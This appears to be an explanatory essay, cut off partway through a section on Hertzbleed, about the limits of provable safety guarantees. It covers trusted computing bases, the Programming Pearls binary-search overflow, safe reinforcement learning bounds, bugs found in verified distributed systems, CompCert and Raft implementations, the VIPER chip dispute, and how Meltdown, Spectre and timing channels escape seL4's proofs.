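# What provable safety guarantees for learning agents can and cannot certify

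## What does a safety proof say, and about what?

A provable safety guarantee is a proved statement that if certain assumptions hold, the system has a certain property. Computer scientists have proved such statements about operating systems, compilers, processors and cryptographic protocols, and machine learning researchers now publish them about agents that learn by trial and error. The property may be modest, such as a program never reading memory outside an array, or ambitious, such as an agent never causing a catastrophe. The proof is always about a mathematical description of the system, so somebody has to judge how well that description fits the real system.

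A safety proof requires a mathematical model and a specification. The model describes the system and its surroundings, including what the program's instructions do, what inputs can arrive, and how the hardware responds. The specification formally states the property to be proved. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) repeats Cohn's remark that verifying a chip relates two mathematical abstractions, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. The proof therefore includes neither the physical chip nor the intentions themselves.

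Most of the proofs of software discussed here are machine-checked, meaning that a proof-checking program has verified every step. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) explains why a computer can do this. A rule of inference such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B") depends only on the form of the sentences, so a program can check that it was applied correctly without understanding what A and B mean. The part of the program that does this checking, called the kernel, can be very small. In HOL Light, a well-known system, it is 200 lines long.

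Writing the proofs used to be the most laborious part. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, at roughly twenty person-years. AI agents have since reduced that labor. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs are typically about 600,000 lines each, but nobody needs to read them because the checker verifies them automatically.

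People still need to read, or take on trust, everything around the proof. This is usually called the trusted computing base, here shortened to trusted base. *QED at Large* (2020) traces the term to work by Rushby in 1981 on computer security. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) defines it as everything that the system relies on to operate correctly but that lies outside the verification effort. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading because, as *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out, a trusted component is one whose failure would spoil the result, whether or not it is trustworthy. The verification boundary, a phrase from the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, is the line between the parts that a proof covers and the parts taken on trust.

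seL4 shows what such a boundary looks like in practice. Its proof reaches down to the C code, and on some processors to the binary code. The developers list what remains in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*: about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that behaves as the model predicts, and no misbehaving device with direct access to memory. Their proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. The developers regard the list as a strength, since a reader who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small items in place of many thousands of lines. That seems right, provided that the list is complete and that somebody does examine it.

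### The binary search in *Programming Pearls*

A much smaller program shows how a program can fail even though its proof holds. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. In the 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this version contained a bug.

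Marché and Filliâtre's *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL* gives a short specification for a function that searches an array of n elements for a value v. The function returns a whole number from −1 to n − 1. If the number is 0 or more, the element at that position equals v. If the array is sorted and the number is −1, v is not in the array.

The argument that the program meets this specification relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and the invariant is that v, if present, lies between them. On each pass the program computes the midpoint, (low + high) / 2 rounded down, and compares the element there with v. If the element is too small, low moves to just above the midpoint; if it is too large, high moves to just below. The range shrinks every time, so the loop must end, and if the range becomes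 empty then v is absent. This argument requires the midpoint to lie between low and high, which is always true for mathematical integers.

In Java, and in C on most machines, the ordinary integer type cannot hold a number above 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In an array of 1.5 billion elements, low starts at 0 and high at 1,499,999,999, so the first midpoint is 749,999,999. If v is larger than the element there, low moves to 750,000,000, and low + high is now 2,249,999,999, which is too large. The sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297, which gives a midpoint of about minus one billion. A Java program then stops with an error, while a C program reads from outside the array with unpredictable results.

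Bloch remarks that such arrays, with about a billion elements or more, were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. He had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it sat for nine years or so until it broke somebody's program. The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which is mathematically equivalent but never produces an intermediate value above high. A reader pointed out that Bloch's first fix for C relied on behaviour that the language standard leaves undefined.

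Every step in Bentley's proof holds for mathematical integers. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that one must consider programs as they run on a real computer. He also notes, as retellings often do not, that Bentley had called the proof "unfinished by some standards" and had asked how one would show the program free of run-time errors, naming word overflow as an example. The caveat was in print from the start, but it was lost as programmers copied the code and remembered that it came with a proof.

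A model that included the limits of machine integers would have caught the bug. Marché and Filliâtre gave the faulty program to a verification tool that takes these limits into account. The tool requires a proof that low + high does not overflow, and no such proof exists. But not every overflow assumption needs to be removed. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020), which concerns a program that isolates other programs from one another, assumes that a 64-bit clock counter never overflows. The counter would take years to overflow, and the assumption is written down where a user can check it.

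### Four ways for a proof and a system to part

Binary search failed because of a false assumption about integers. It could have failed in three other ways.

The proof itself could have been wrong. If Bentley had moved low to the midpoint instead of just above it, the range could have stopped shrinking with two elements left, and the loop would have run forever. That case is easy to overlook in a proof on paper. Machine checking removes nearly all of this risk, though the checker may still have a flaw or someone may use it incorrectly. seL4's developers advise readers who worry about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

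The specification might have been wrong or empty. Without its last sentence, the one about −1, it would be satisfied by a function that always returns −1 without looking at the array. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random number generator specified only as a function that returns a value between 0 and 1. A function that returns the same number every time meets that specification. A proof checker cannot detect such errors, so *SoK* (2026), on the verification of zero-knowledge proof systems, counts the theorem statements themselves as part of the trusted base. A specification can also be sound but too narrow. Lim and colleagues describe a small library with a proof that opening a stream of data, reading from it once and closing it never causes a crash. The proof is correct but doesn't cover repeated reads, and a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes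 from beyond the end.

A verified program can fail because an assumption is false, as Bentley's was, or because the fault lies outside the verification boundary. A binary search with the corrected midpoint will still give wrong answers if the compiler mistranslates it or if another program rewrites the array during the search. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a recent example. Testing a verified version of the zlib compression library with generated inputs revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of the verified code, which the proof did not cover.

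False assumptions and failures outside the boundary overlap, because leaving a compiler unverified amounts to assuming that it works. A workable test is whether the proof uses the false statement. Bentley's argument uses the statement that the midpoint lies between low and high, and a specific step fails when that is false. No step depends on a statement about the compiler, so a compiler bug counts as a failure outside the boundary. Some critics deny that anyone can prove a running program correct at all, but even if they are right, the four ways a proof and a program's behavior can differ still matter, because each calls for a different check.

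### From programs to learning agents

Unlike Bentley's program, which was finished before the proof began, a learning agent keeps changing. Most proofs about such agents describe them in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and learning means changing the policy based on what followed earlier actions.

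The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history, which is already an assumption about the world. For safety, researchers often add a cost and a limit on it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the transitions as

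x_{t+1} = f\*(x_t, a_t) + w_t

where x is the state, a the action, w random noise, and f\* a function that the agent does not know.

The difficulty comes from that unknown function. One can verify a learning algorithm's code line by line, but the policy in use in the tenth week depends on the data from the first nine, and those data depend on the environment and on what the agent did in it. A proof made in advance therefore has to hold for all the data that might arrive from every environment the model allows. If the model allows every environment, no proof of safety is possible, because any first action is disastrous in some environment. Vignola and colleagues also say that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

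Their own assumptions are typical of the field. They assume that the agent starts with an approximate model of the dynamics and a known bound, B, on its error, and that at least one policy stays within the cost limit, with some margin, under all the dynamics compatible with that starting knowledge. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) separates methods that are safe throughout learning from methods that are safe only once learning has converged, and notes that safety throughout learning usually requires such extra assumptions. Safety only after convergence is of little use for an agent whose early mistakes can be fatal.

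Bentley's readers could have looked up the largest possible integer in the processor's manual, but B for a robot in an unfamiliar building has to be estimated from data or a simulator. The guarantee is then about as good as the estimate. Guarantees for learners are therefore likely to fail more often because of a false assumption than because of a faulty proof.

### Always, with high probability, on average

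Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest hold in every case the model covers. For example, the proofs about open-source libraries cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Guarantees for learning agents are rarely this strong, and sometimes the model's assumptions make that impossible. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which can push the state any distance with some tiny probability, so no policy could guarantee that a robot stays inside a bounded safe region.

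A weaker form of guarantee holds only with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual version, in which the agent stays inside a safe set throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen beforehand. If δ is 0.01 for each run and the runs are independent, the chance of completing a hundred runs without a failure may be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A guarantee that covers all hundred runs jointly at the same δ is far stronger, though the two can look similar in an abstract.

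The third form limits an average. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1 per run. A policy that has a cost of 1 in every run meets it, and so does a policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. If a cost of 1,000 stands for an irreversible error, one that no later behaviour can correct, the average doesn't show whether a policy ever makes one. Bounds on regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a chosen reference policy, also don't limit the loss at any single step.

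If the expected number of steps an agent spends outside the safe set is at most δ, then the probability that it ever leaves the set is also at most δ. The converse is false. A robot that leaves in 1 per cent of runs, and then stays out for 500 steps, spends an average of 5 steps per run outside the set.

A single theorem can combine a high-probability guarantee with a guarantee about averages. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of their sampled models, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. With δ at 0.05, this means 90 per cent confidence in a statement about averages, and they note that it does not cap the cost of each individual run. "Safe with high probability" therefore does not mean here that the robot will probably never crash.

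## How did software fail after it was proved correct?

Bentley's binary search was a few lines long, and he proved it correct on paper. Machine-checked proofs now cover programs of tens of thousands of lines, and several groups of researchers have tested such programs for remaining faults. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three of them.

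All three are distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if some crash. The servers keep their copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules about which messages to send and how to respond. The protocol has to work even when messages arrive late or a server crashes halfway through a task, and programmers often get such protocols wrong.

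### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Of the three systems, IronFleet implements a protocol called MultiPaxos and Verdi implements one called Raft. Both protocols make a group of servers behave like one server that handles requests one at a time, a property called linearizability. Chapar is designed to provide a weaker property, causal consistency, which means that a client who can see the effect of an event can also see its cause. All three systems are research prototypes of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines.

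The verified code in these systems reaches the network and the disk through a shim layer, unverified code that connects it to the operating system. The proofs depend on assumptions about how that layer behaves. Fonseca and colleagues looked for such assumptions in the code, specifications and documentation, and then tried to break them. They built a tool that reorders and duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and produces spurious operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs known from ordinary distributed systems.

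| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the Chapar bugs broke causal consistency, the property its developers had proved. Client A stores the value "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers a second copy of the packet that carried A's first write, and a Chapar server applies it again, which restores "NA". Client C then reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first, even though B wrote "Reply" after reading "Request".

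Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. An old update always passes that check. The algorithm's designers had assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's shim layer sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat packets. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds whenever communication has the properties stated in their model, but UDP does not have those properties.

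A bug in Verdi arose in code generated from a verified function. When a crashed server rejoins the group, the leader builds a list of the log entries that the server missed. The function that builds the list calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited region of memory. If the returning server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The returning server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually the whole group. The proof did not model stack memory, much as Bentley's proof did not model the largest possible integer.

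IronFleet's verification tools could accept a program without proving anything about it. A build program called NuBuild ran the verifier, Dafny, on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny still printed the number of errors found, followed by a line reporting the crash. NuBuild read only the first line, so after a crash it accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The IronFleet download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash.

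IronFleet's specification also had a gap. It did not require the servers to execute each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature. Without it, a client that resends a request to add 1 to a counter might increase the counter by 2. The developers answered that they had known of the omission and that their understanding of linearizability does not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

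Of the 11 shim-layer bugs, nine made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar set out to prove only safety properties, meaning that the system never does certain wrong things, such as returning inconsistent data. A stopped server does none of these things, so many of these bugs do not contradict any theorem, although anyone running the system would call them failures.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs, though they looked specifically for them. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. With so small a share, three prototypes might have had no protocol bugs even without verification. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocols themselves, which are closer to what the prototypes contain, the share rises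 to 12 of 58. At that ratio, one would expect about three protocol bugs alongside the 11 in the shim layers. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts directly, since the ordinary systems are larger and have far more users. The absence of protocol bugs is some evidence that the proofs prevented them, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

### The same tests on verified and ordinary compilers

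Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same tests on a verified compiler and on ordinary ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. These programs avoid everything the C standard leaves undefined or unspecified, so each has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

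Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two most popular open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof covers programs that CompCert compiles successfully and that do nothing undefined when they run. For these programs, it guarantees that the assembly code (the readable form of a processor's instructions) has the same observable behaviour as the source.

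Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in its unverified front end, the part that first reads and interprets the C source. One affected a function that returns −1 <= (1 && x). Since (1 && x) can only be 0 or 1, the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The compiled function returned 0, as it would if −1 were read as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

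Two further bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor's assembly language. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The model didn't limit the size of that field because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, to reject such values. The assembler did reject them, so no faulty program ran. Yang and colleagues also made CompCert crash a handful of times. CompCert's theorem doesn't rule out crashes because it covers only successful compilations.

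Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which rearranges and simplifies a program to make it faster, but it found many in the middle ends of other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, its development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors. Csmith does not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not extend to those features. The tests of the other compilers had the same limits, so the contrast is still convincing.

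Monniaux and Boulmé later found that the bugs reported since then also lay outside CompCert's verified parts, mostly in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly code. Developers have also found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker. To affect CompCert, such a bug would have to make Coq accept a false proof that a faulty optimization is correct, and the optimization would have to fail so rarely that tests missed it. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this highly unlikely to happen by accident, and nothing in the testing record suggests otherwise.

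### What seL4's developers assume

A plain statement that the network must never repeat a packet would have made the Chapar bug easy to predict. The seL4 developers' list of assumptions is a statement of this kind, and it has changed over time. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler was correct. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for some processors, so their users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker if they build the kernel with the right settings.

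The assumptions still on the list require different kinds of trust. One is that the assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which keep copies of recently used data, and its tables for translating memory addresses. Another concerns virtual memory, which the kernel uses to keep programs apart but which can also affect how the kernel reaches its own data. seL4's developers justify this assumption by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour, but the proof checker can't confirm that the set is complete. They say that users have to trust them on this and that human error is possible.

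Whether other assumptions hold depends on the system where the kernel is installed. For example, if a device has direct access to memory, the proof holds only if somebody also verifies its driver. The proofs also differ between processors, and seL4's developers point users to a list of the configurations that each proof covers.

In return, the proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and null pointer dereferences (attempts to follow a pointer that leads nowhere). The developers say they once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct, and that other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. They conclude that every item on the list could in theory be removed, though some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

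### Raft, where the proof covered the design

Verdi's version of Raft is unusual because its proof covers the running program. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues had to find and prove 90 invariants to show that its servers never apply different commands at the same position in the sequence, as they report in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. Most companies that use Raft run other implementations, which programmers wrote from the published description. The proof covers the protocol that these implementations are meant to follow, but not their code.

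TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, reported in 2026 that they had found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. They name HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In their very simple test, three servers received random commands and each computed a running hash, a short number that depends on all the commands so far. If two servers have different hashes after the same number of commands, the implementation has failed. Faults in the simulated network were enough to make every implementation fail this way.

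They describe three bugs in HashiCorp Raft in detail. To follow the most serious one, it helps to know that Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader puts clients' commands in a log, labels each entry with the current term and sends copies to the other servers. The protocol relies on there never being two different entries with the same position and the same term. The failure happens like this:

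1. A network fault delays messages between servers A and B. A becomes leader for term 5, and B becomes leader for term 6.
2. A client sends command X to A, which has not yet received any message from B. A starts to prepare a log entry for X.
3. A heartbeat from B, a routine message showing that the leader is still running, reaches A with the number 6. A's current term changes from 5 to 6.
4. A finishes the entry and labels X with term 6. B has meanwhile put a different command, Y, at the same position in term 6.
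5. Some servers apply X and others apply Y, and their data diverge.

The Raft paper assumes that a server completes each operation before it starts the next, which would rule out step 3. HashiCorp's programmers had moved heartbeat handling to a separate thread, probably so that busy servers would not miss heartbeats and trigger needless elections. But a heartbeat can also change the current term, so the two threads can interfere with each other.

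The other two bugs leave data intact but stop servers from working. In Raft, the leader sends a complete snapshot of the data to a server that has fallen far behind. HashiCorp Raft omitted the rule that this server must discard its old log if the log conflicts with the snapshot. When they conflict, the server rejects every new entry and the leader keeps sending snapshots indefinitely. The third bug can occur when a leader loses its position while handing over to a chosen successor. A flag stays set, and if the old leader later becomes leader again, it refuses all requests until somebody restarts it. Raft's formal specification covered neither snapshots nor planned handovers.

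Antithesis has a commercial interest in showing that proved software still needs testing, but it published its test program and a bug report. The developers of the database etcd also say that Antithesis's testing found a critical bug in all their stable releases, though they do not attribute the bug to Raft. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), a paper by researchers outside the company, reports that gaps between specifications and code are common because programmers optimize the code and rarely add the optimizations to the specification. In the coordination service ZooKeeper, for example, a step that is indivisible in the protocol runs as several simultaneous operations. The same kind of gap caused the heartbeat bug.

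### The November 2026 proofs

One way to close such gaps is to prove the design that the programmers actually built. Engineers often describe designs in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system moves from one state to the next, and then use a model checker to try every possible sequence of steps. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a post on a blog about distributed systems, explains that model checking takes little computation only for small cases, such as three servers and values from 1 to 4. A proof covers all sizes at once, but it used to take so much expertise that almost nobody wrote one. AI has reduced the need for that expertise. The best model completed 44.3 per cent of the 70 hardest tasks in a set of 265 proof tasks about real systems and protocols.

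Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes proofs for two production libraries, HashiCorp Raft and etcd-raft. The AI model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models of the two designs from their source code. The company's staff decided which features to include and reviewed the safety properties by hand. They then alternated between model checking, testing and attempting proofs, and corrected the code or the model whenever they found a problem. The finished proofs show, among other things, that no term has two leaders and that servers never apply different commands at the same position.

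These proofs cover much more than the original ones did. For both libraries, they include snapshots and planned handovers of leadership. They also include changes to the group's membership for etcd-raft, which deliberately departs from the Raft paper on this point, but not for HashiCorp Raft. The proofs apply to the corrected designs, so they give no assurance about a copy of either library that lacks the fixes.

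Antithesis names only safety properties. A server that stays stuck forever violates none of them, so these theorems would not rule out the snapshot loop or the stuck flag, even though the models now include both features.

The link between the models and the code is also weaker than a proof. Antithesis uses trace validation, in which a tool records what the program does during a test and checks that the TLA+ model allows the same sequence of steps. Kuppe notes in *Trace Validation* that this covers only some of the program's possible executions. A rare interaction between threads that never occurs during testing could still make the code do something the model doesn't allow, and HashiCorp's heartbeat bug was such an interaction. Testing with deliberate network faults makes these interactions more likely to appear, but it cannot guarantee that all of them do. Proofs about the code itself would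 avoid this problem, but Antithesis points out that recent AI-written proofs of software libraries model only single-threaded code.

### Why the failures gather at the boundary

Nearly all of these bugs arose at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, and the verified parts were markedly more reliable. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this is because a bug in a verified component requires two mistakes, one by the programmer and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide it, whereas one mistake is enough in unverified code. CompCert is the best evidence for this. Its front end, while still unproved, had the same kind of silent errors as other compilers, but the tests found none in its verified middle end.

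Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the cores of the verifiers, so their results do not show that those parts are sound. The boundary between what was proved and what was not can also be hard to see in the source code. Verdi's stack overflow happened inside a function generated from verified code, and the cause was a resource that the model left out. Someone checking a verified system should therefore ask what the model omits as well as which files have no proof.

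The interface code in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied was small. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, and tests aimed only at those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Engineers can also extend proofs to code that was previously unverified. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome uses CompCert to compile safety software for nuclear power plants. The company avoids CompCert's unproved extensions. Another program generates the C code from engineers' diagrams, and a checker that shares no source code with the generator compares the C code with the diagrams before CompCert compiles it. When Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert was copying blocks of data inefficiently, they traced the problem to unverified code in its last stage and wrote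 a replacement with a machine-checked proof. The change was meant to make the compiled software faster, but it also reduced the amount of code that has to be trusted without proof.

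## How did hardware undermine proofs that were sound?

seL4's developers, like everyone who proves software correct, assume that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes. Attacks published since 2018 have extracted secrets from ordinary processors that were doing exactly that. The manual describes what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes or how much power it uses, and the attacks worked through time and power. An older dispute, about a British processor called VIPER, shows how easily people turn a sound proof about one description of a chip into a claim about the chip itself.

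### VIPER and the word "verified"

John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw of the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed the VIPER chip in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple enough to analyse and described it at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on memory and registers. The second, the major-state machine, divides each instruction into steps. The third, the block model, shows components such as the arithmetic unit and how they connect. The fourth is a gate-level design detailed enough to manufacture.

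Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the machine-checked proofs. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed all the evidence for NASA and found the following:

| Descriptions compared | Evidence that they agree |
|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Top level and block model | Unfinished machine-checked proof |
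| Block model and gate-level design | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns |

Cullyer had done the first proof by hand in three weeks. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million steps of inference, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. It exposed errors the hand proof had missed. For example, the major-state machine checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched.

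The manufactured chips did not have these errors. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, did not find this reassuring, because the manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents. If errors in the model did not reach the chip, then an error-free model was weak evidence about the chip. Her completed proof also depended only on the order of the steps. The same unevaluated expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the theorem would have held even if the unit added incorrectly.

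The block model did include arithmetic. Cohn derived what the model does for each instruction, in a partial proof of more than seven million steps, but stopped in 1988 before proving that the results match the top-level specification. Below the block model, the designers relied on simulation. They never proved that their test patterns covered every case, and they tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate 4-bit slices.

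Advertisements nevertheless promised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification, and one claimed that the proof covered the gate-level design. Cohn wrote that the gate-level claim could be called false. She also noted that the top-level specification left out how the chip resets and what it does when memory does not respond, so no proof against that specification could show that either feature worked. She wanted anyone who called a chip verified to state which levels and features the proof covered, and under what assumptions.

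Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991 for negligent misrepresentation. The ministry denied the allegations and required £75,000 as security for its legal costs, as The Independent reported in an article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). Charter stopped trading that May and dropped the case, so the High Court never decided what counts as a proof. Its managing director blamed losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. The chip had sold poorly, partly because it was too slow for many uses.

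Nobody had found a bug in VIPER, but part of the argument for its gate-level design was missing altogether. MacKenzie records the objection that Brock and Hunt's standard was too strict, because most of mathematics has no fully formal proof either. That is a fair point about informal arguments, but it doesn't address the missing part. Kershaw, the project leader, replied in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that a newer tool had since confirmed most of the gate-level design of a later version. He accepted that nobody could claim a strict mathematical proof of a physical device.

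### Meltdown and Spectre

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and executing them before earlier ones have finished, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and the registers and memory look as though those instructions had never run. But any data they loaded stays in the processor's cache, and a program can detect this because cached data takes less time to read.

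Meltdown, an attack published in 2018, reads the operating system's memory through traces left in the processor's cache. The attacking program tries to read a secret byte that it has no permission to read. An affected processor refuses, but only after it has started on the instructions that follow. These use the byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and load what is there. The processor then discards the results of these instructions, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte because its data is already in the cache.

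Spectre, published at the same time, makes a victim program leak its own secrets. Suppose a program checks whether a position lies inside an array before reading from it. An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts the check will succeed, then supplies one far outside the array. The processor reads that location speculatively, and if the program's next read depends on the value there, that read again leaves a trace in the cache.

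A proof that this program never reads outside its array is still correct, because the proof models the processor using only instructions that complete, and none of those reads outside the array. But the proof no longer implies that data outside the array are safe from an attacker who controls the position.

seL4's proof of confidentiality rules out storage channels, in which one program changes something that another program can read. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) explains that the proof does not model time, so it does not cover timing channels. The proof that seL4's code matches its specification also still holds, because instructions that the processor runs and then discards do not change what the code computes. But timing channels disprove the natural conclusion that programs with separate memory cannot learn each other's secrets. seL4's developers had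 not claimed this, since their stated assumptions exclude timing, but most people want it from isolation.

### Time protection in seL4

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers had once thought such a proof infeasible. The attacks they now want to rule out include prime-and-probe, in which a spy program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then times itself reading the data back. A slow read means that the other program has displaced that item, which reveals something about the memory that program used. Two cooperating programs can pass messages this way even if they share no memory.

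Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should prevent such leaks by default, just as they already protect memory, and built this protection into a version of seL4. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches outside the processor core. It cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside the core, so it erases them whenever it switches programs. Erasing takes longer if the last program changed more data, so the delay could itself leak information. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program.

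*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction to erase many of these components, so software could not close some of the channels. Researchers in Zürich and Sydney then added such an instruction, called fence.t, to an openly published processor design. It increased the chip's area by 0.4 per cent. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted it to a more complex processor that executes instructions out of order, where it reduced performance by 1.0 per cent.

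A proof might seem to need an exact model of how long every instruction takes, which manufacturers do not publish. Heiser and colleagues found a way round this. Suppose that a step in a program takes time

t = f(m)

where m is the state of the caches and other hidden components that affect that step, and f is an unknown function. If no other program can influence m, then no other program can influence t, whatever f is. The proof only has to show that the kernel divides and erases the components correctly and always waits long enough. It still relies on assumptions about the hardware, namely that the mechanisms for dividing and erasing work and that they cover everything that affects execution time.

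The order in which a program accesses memory is also unknown, because processors may rearrange it. Buckley and colleagues therefore prove their result for every order of accesses within a set of addresses that the program might touch. They show that a kernel provides time protection if it keeps this set inside the program's own partition and the hardware meets a stated list of requirements. The result applies to programs that run on a single processor core and do not communicate with each other.

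Connecting this theorem to seL4's code has been harder. The original plan was to record the touched addresses in seL4's abstract specification, but many existing proofs depend on nothing changing at the points where that record changes. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counts more than 685 breakages, on top of those the group had already repaired. In September, the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) described the work as ongoing after a "crucial rethink". seL4's finished confidentiality proof still leaves out timing, as does its version for 64-bit Arm processors, which the company Proofcraft completed, according to the seL4 Foundation.

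### Hertzbleed

Cryptographers guard against timing attacks by writing constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Researchers can prove that a program follows these rules. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella et al., 2022) showed that a program that follows them can still leak secrets through its running time.

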